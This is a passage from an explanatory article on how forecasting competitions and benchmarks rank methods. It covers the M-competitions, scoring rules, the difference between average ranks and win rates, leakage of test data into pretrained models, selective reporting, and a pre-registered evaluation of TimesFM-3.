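First places are harder to interpret. Smyl had the lowest sMAPE on 18.5% of the series, and Pedregal's team did on 14.2%, despite coming tenth overall. A method can finish first often because it makes risky forecasts that are accurate on some series and inaccurate on others. It can also finish first more often if its forecasts differ from the rest, because methods with similar forecasts tend to do well on the same series and split the first places among themselves.

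### One criterion fixed in advance

The first M-Competition had seven participants, all known personally to the organiser. M5 attracted 8229 people from 101 countries and offered $100,000 in prizes, so it needed an indisputable ranking. Makridakis and colleagues gave each of its two contests a single criterion and ran both on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. A contest's host normally publishes one formula at the start, and the site uses it to score every entry and update a public leaderboard.

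This arrangement follows Gneiting's advice to announce the measure before anyone forecasts, and it stops the organisers from switching to another measure after seeing the results. But the leaderboard then shows only what the formula captures. M5's leaderboard, for example, did not show that the runner-up did worse than the best benchmark on most of the series.

An organiser can avoid the problem by letting one measure decide the prizes and publishing others beside it, as M4 did. The deciding measure must be chosen more carefully than the others because entrants have a reason to exploit it. In M4's contest for prediction intervals, it was a scaled interval score, which adds the width of each 95% interval to a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The University of Nicosia also published how far each method's coverage, the share of outcomes inside its intervals,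 was from 95%. Coverage is easy to understand, but if it had decided the prizes, an entrant could have submitted extremely wide intervals for 95% of the forecasts and extremely narrow ones for the rest, and come close to a perfect score without forecasting anything.

### Average ranks and win rates in recent benchmarks

Developers of pretrained forecasting models compete by reporting results on public benchmarks, which have no closing date, so new models keep joining the leaderboards. Two of the most common benchmarks are GIFT-Eval (2024) and fev-bench (2025). Ebrahim and colleagues note that both include classical methods and the seasonal naive forecast among their baselines.

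GIFT-Eval scores point forecasts by the MASE and probabilistic forecasts by the CRPS, and divides each score by that of the seasonal naive forecast. It also ranks the models on each task and averages the ranks. In a version of the leaderboard's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, the overall table is in order of test-data leakage first and MASE rank second. (Leakage means that a model saw some of the test data during training.)

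Fev-bench reports an average win rate and a skill score. The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models, across all tasks, in which a model has the lower error. The skill score is the percentage by which a model reduces the error of the seasonal naive forecast, based on the geometric mean of their error ratios across tasks. If a model's error is 0.5 times that of the seasonal naive forecast on one task and 0.8 times on another, the geometric mean is 0.63 and the skill score is 37%.

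Average ranks and average win rates contain the same information when they use the same measure. If k models take part without ties and a model's average win rate is W, its average rank is

1 + (k − 1) × (1 − W).

With five models, a win rate of 75% means an average rank of 2, so a benchmark that reported both would give the same information twice. It would be better to report a win rate and a skill score, because only the skill score depends on the size of the errors.

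Average ranks and average win rates both depend on which other models take part. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, so A leads on both measures. If someone then enters model C, a slightly worse copy of B that finishes just behind it every time, B overtakes A on both.

| Model | Rank on tasks 1 to 3 | Rank on tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
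| A, without C | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 60% |
| B, without C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 40% |
| A, with C | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 60% |
| B, with C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 20% |

B overtakes A even though neither has changed a forecast, because C pushes A down one place on the two tasks where B wins and never lowers B's rank. On a real leaderboard, a developer could produce this effect unintentionally by entering several versions of the same model.

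Average ranks also depend on the number of methods compared, an objection raised in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. In the 1982 report, for example, 24 methods forecast the sample of 111 series, so their ranks averaged 12.5, but only 21 forecast the full collection, so their ranks averaged 11. A method's average rank on the sample therefore wasn't comparable with its average rank on the full collection.

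Comparing models in pairs removes the problem. If A beats B on 60% of the tasks, it does so whether or not C takes part, and the ratio of their geometric mean errors doesn't depend on C either. Cerqueira and colleagues use win rates between two models. They also use expected shortfall, a measure from finance, which is a model's average error on the chosen percentage of series where it does worst. With 100 series and a share of 10%, it is the average error on the model's ten worst series. A model that wins often but occasionally fails badly would have both a high win rate and a high expected shortfall.

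No combination of accuracy measures can detect leakage, because a model trained on the test data scores well on all of them. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. It found that only about 6% of the datasets appeared in none of the models' training data.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

When a competition publishes more measures, more entrants can find one on which they did well. Suppose ten entries are equally accurate, so each has a 10% chance of coming first on any one measure. With five unrelated measures, an entry has a 41% chance of coming first on at least one. Real measures are closely related, so the true figure is lower, but an entry that leads on one measure out of five may still have been lucky.

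Developers can also report selectively by publishing no results at all. Nearly 20 years after M3, Hyndman wrote that software companies had presumably tried to improve their results on its data, but that none, to his knowledge, had published updated figures. He reported the sMAPE, MAPE and MASE together for the methods in his own forecasting software.

A single summary can mix figures that aren't comparable. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) describes M4 as the end of a long "forecasting winter" in which complex methods could not beat simple ones. It contrasts the M4 winner's 19.3% improvement over Naive 2, without naming the measure, with a 1979 study in which Box-Jenkins had a MAPE 1.4% worse than Naive 2's. It also says that Theta's sMAPE in M3 was 2.46% more accurate than Naive 2's. But Theta beat the stronger Comb benchmark by about 4% in M3, so the 2.46% is probably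 a difference in percentage points, not a relative gain. M4's winner did improve on Comb by more than M3's had (9.4% against about 4%), but the Naive 2 figures make the difference look much larger.

Armstrong and Lusk recommended in 1983 that future studies state their hypotheses before looking at the data. Ebrahim and colleagues did this when they tested TimesFM-3 in 2026, a model whose developers report that it is the top pretrained model on three public benchmarks. Ebrahim's team fixed their methods, measures, statistical tests and five hypotheses on 8 September, before producing any forecasts. Their main measure was the MASE, but they also reported the RMSSE, a scaled pinball loss, and the coverage and width of prediction intervals. They recorded every later change, including a decision to drop the Diebold-Mariano test.

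Ebrahim and colleagues defined their most striking comparison after the tests, however, and they label it as such. Across 36 combinations of process and series length, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one combination. They also report that automatic ARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62 without the scenarios that gave it only two seasonal cycles to learn from, so TimesFM-3's advantage would be much smaller on longer histories. On the test period of 1000 monthly series from M4, TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the entries that finished fifth to seventh in 2018.
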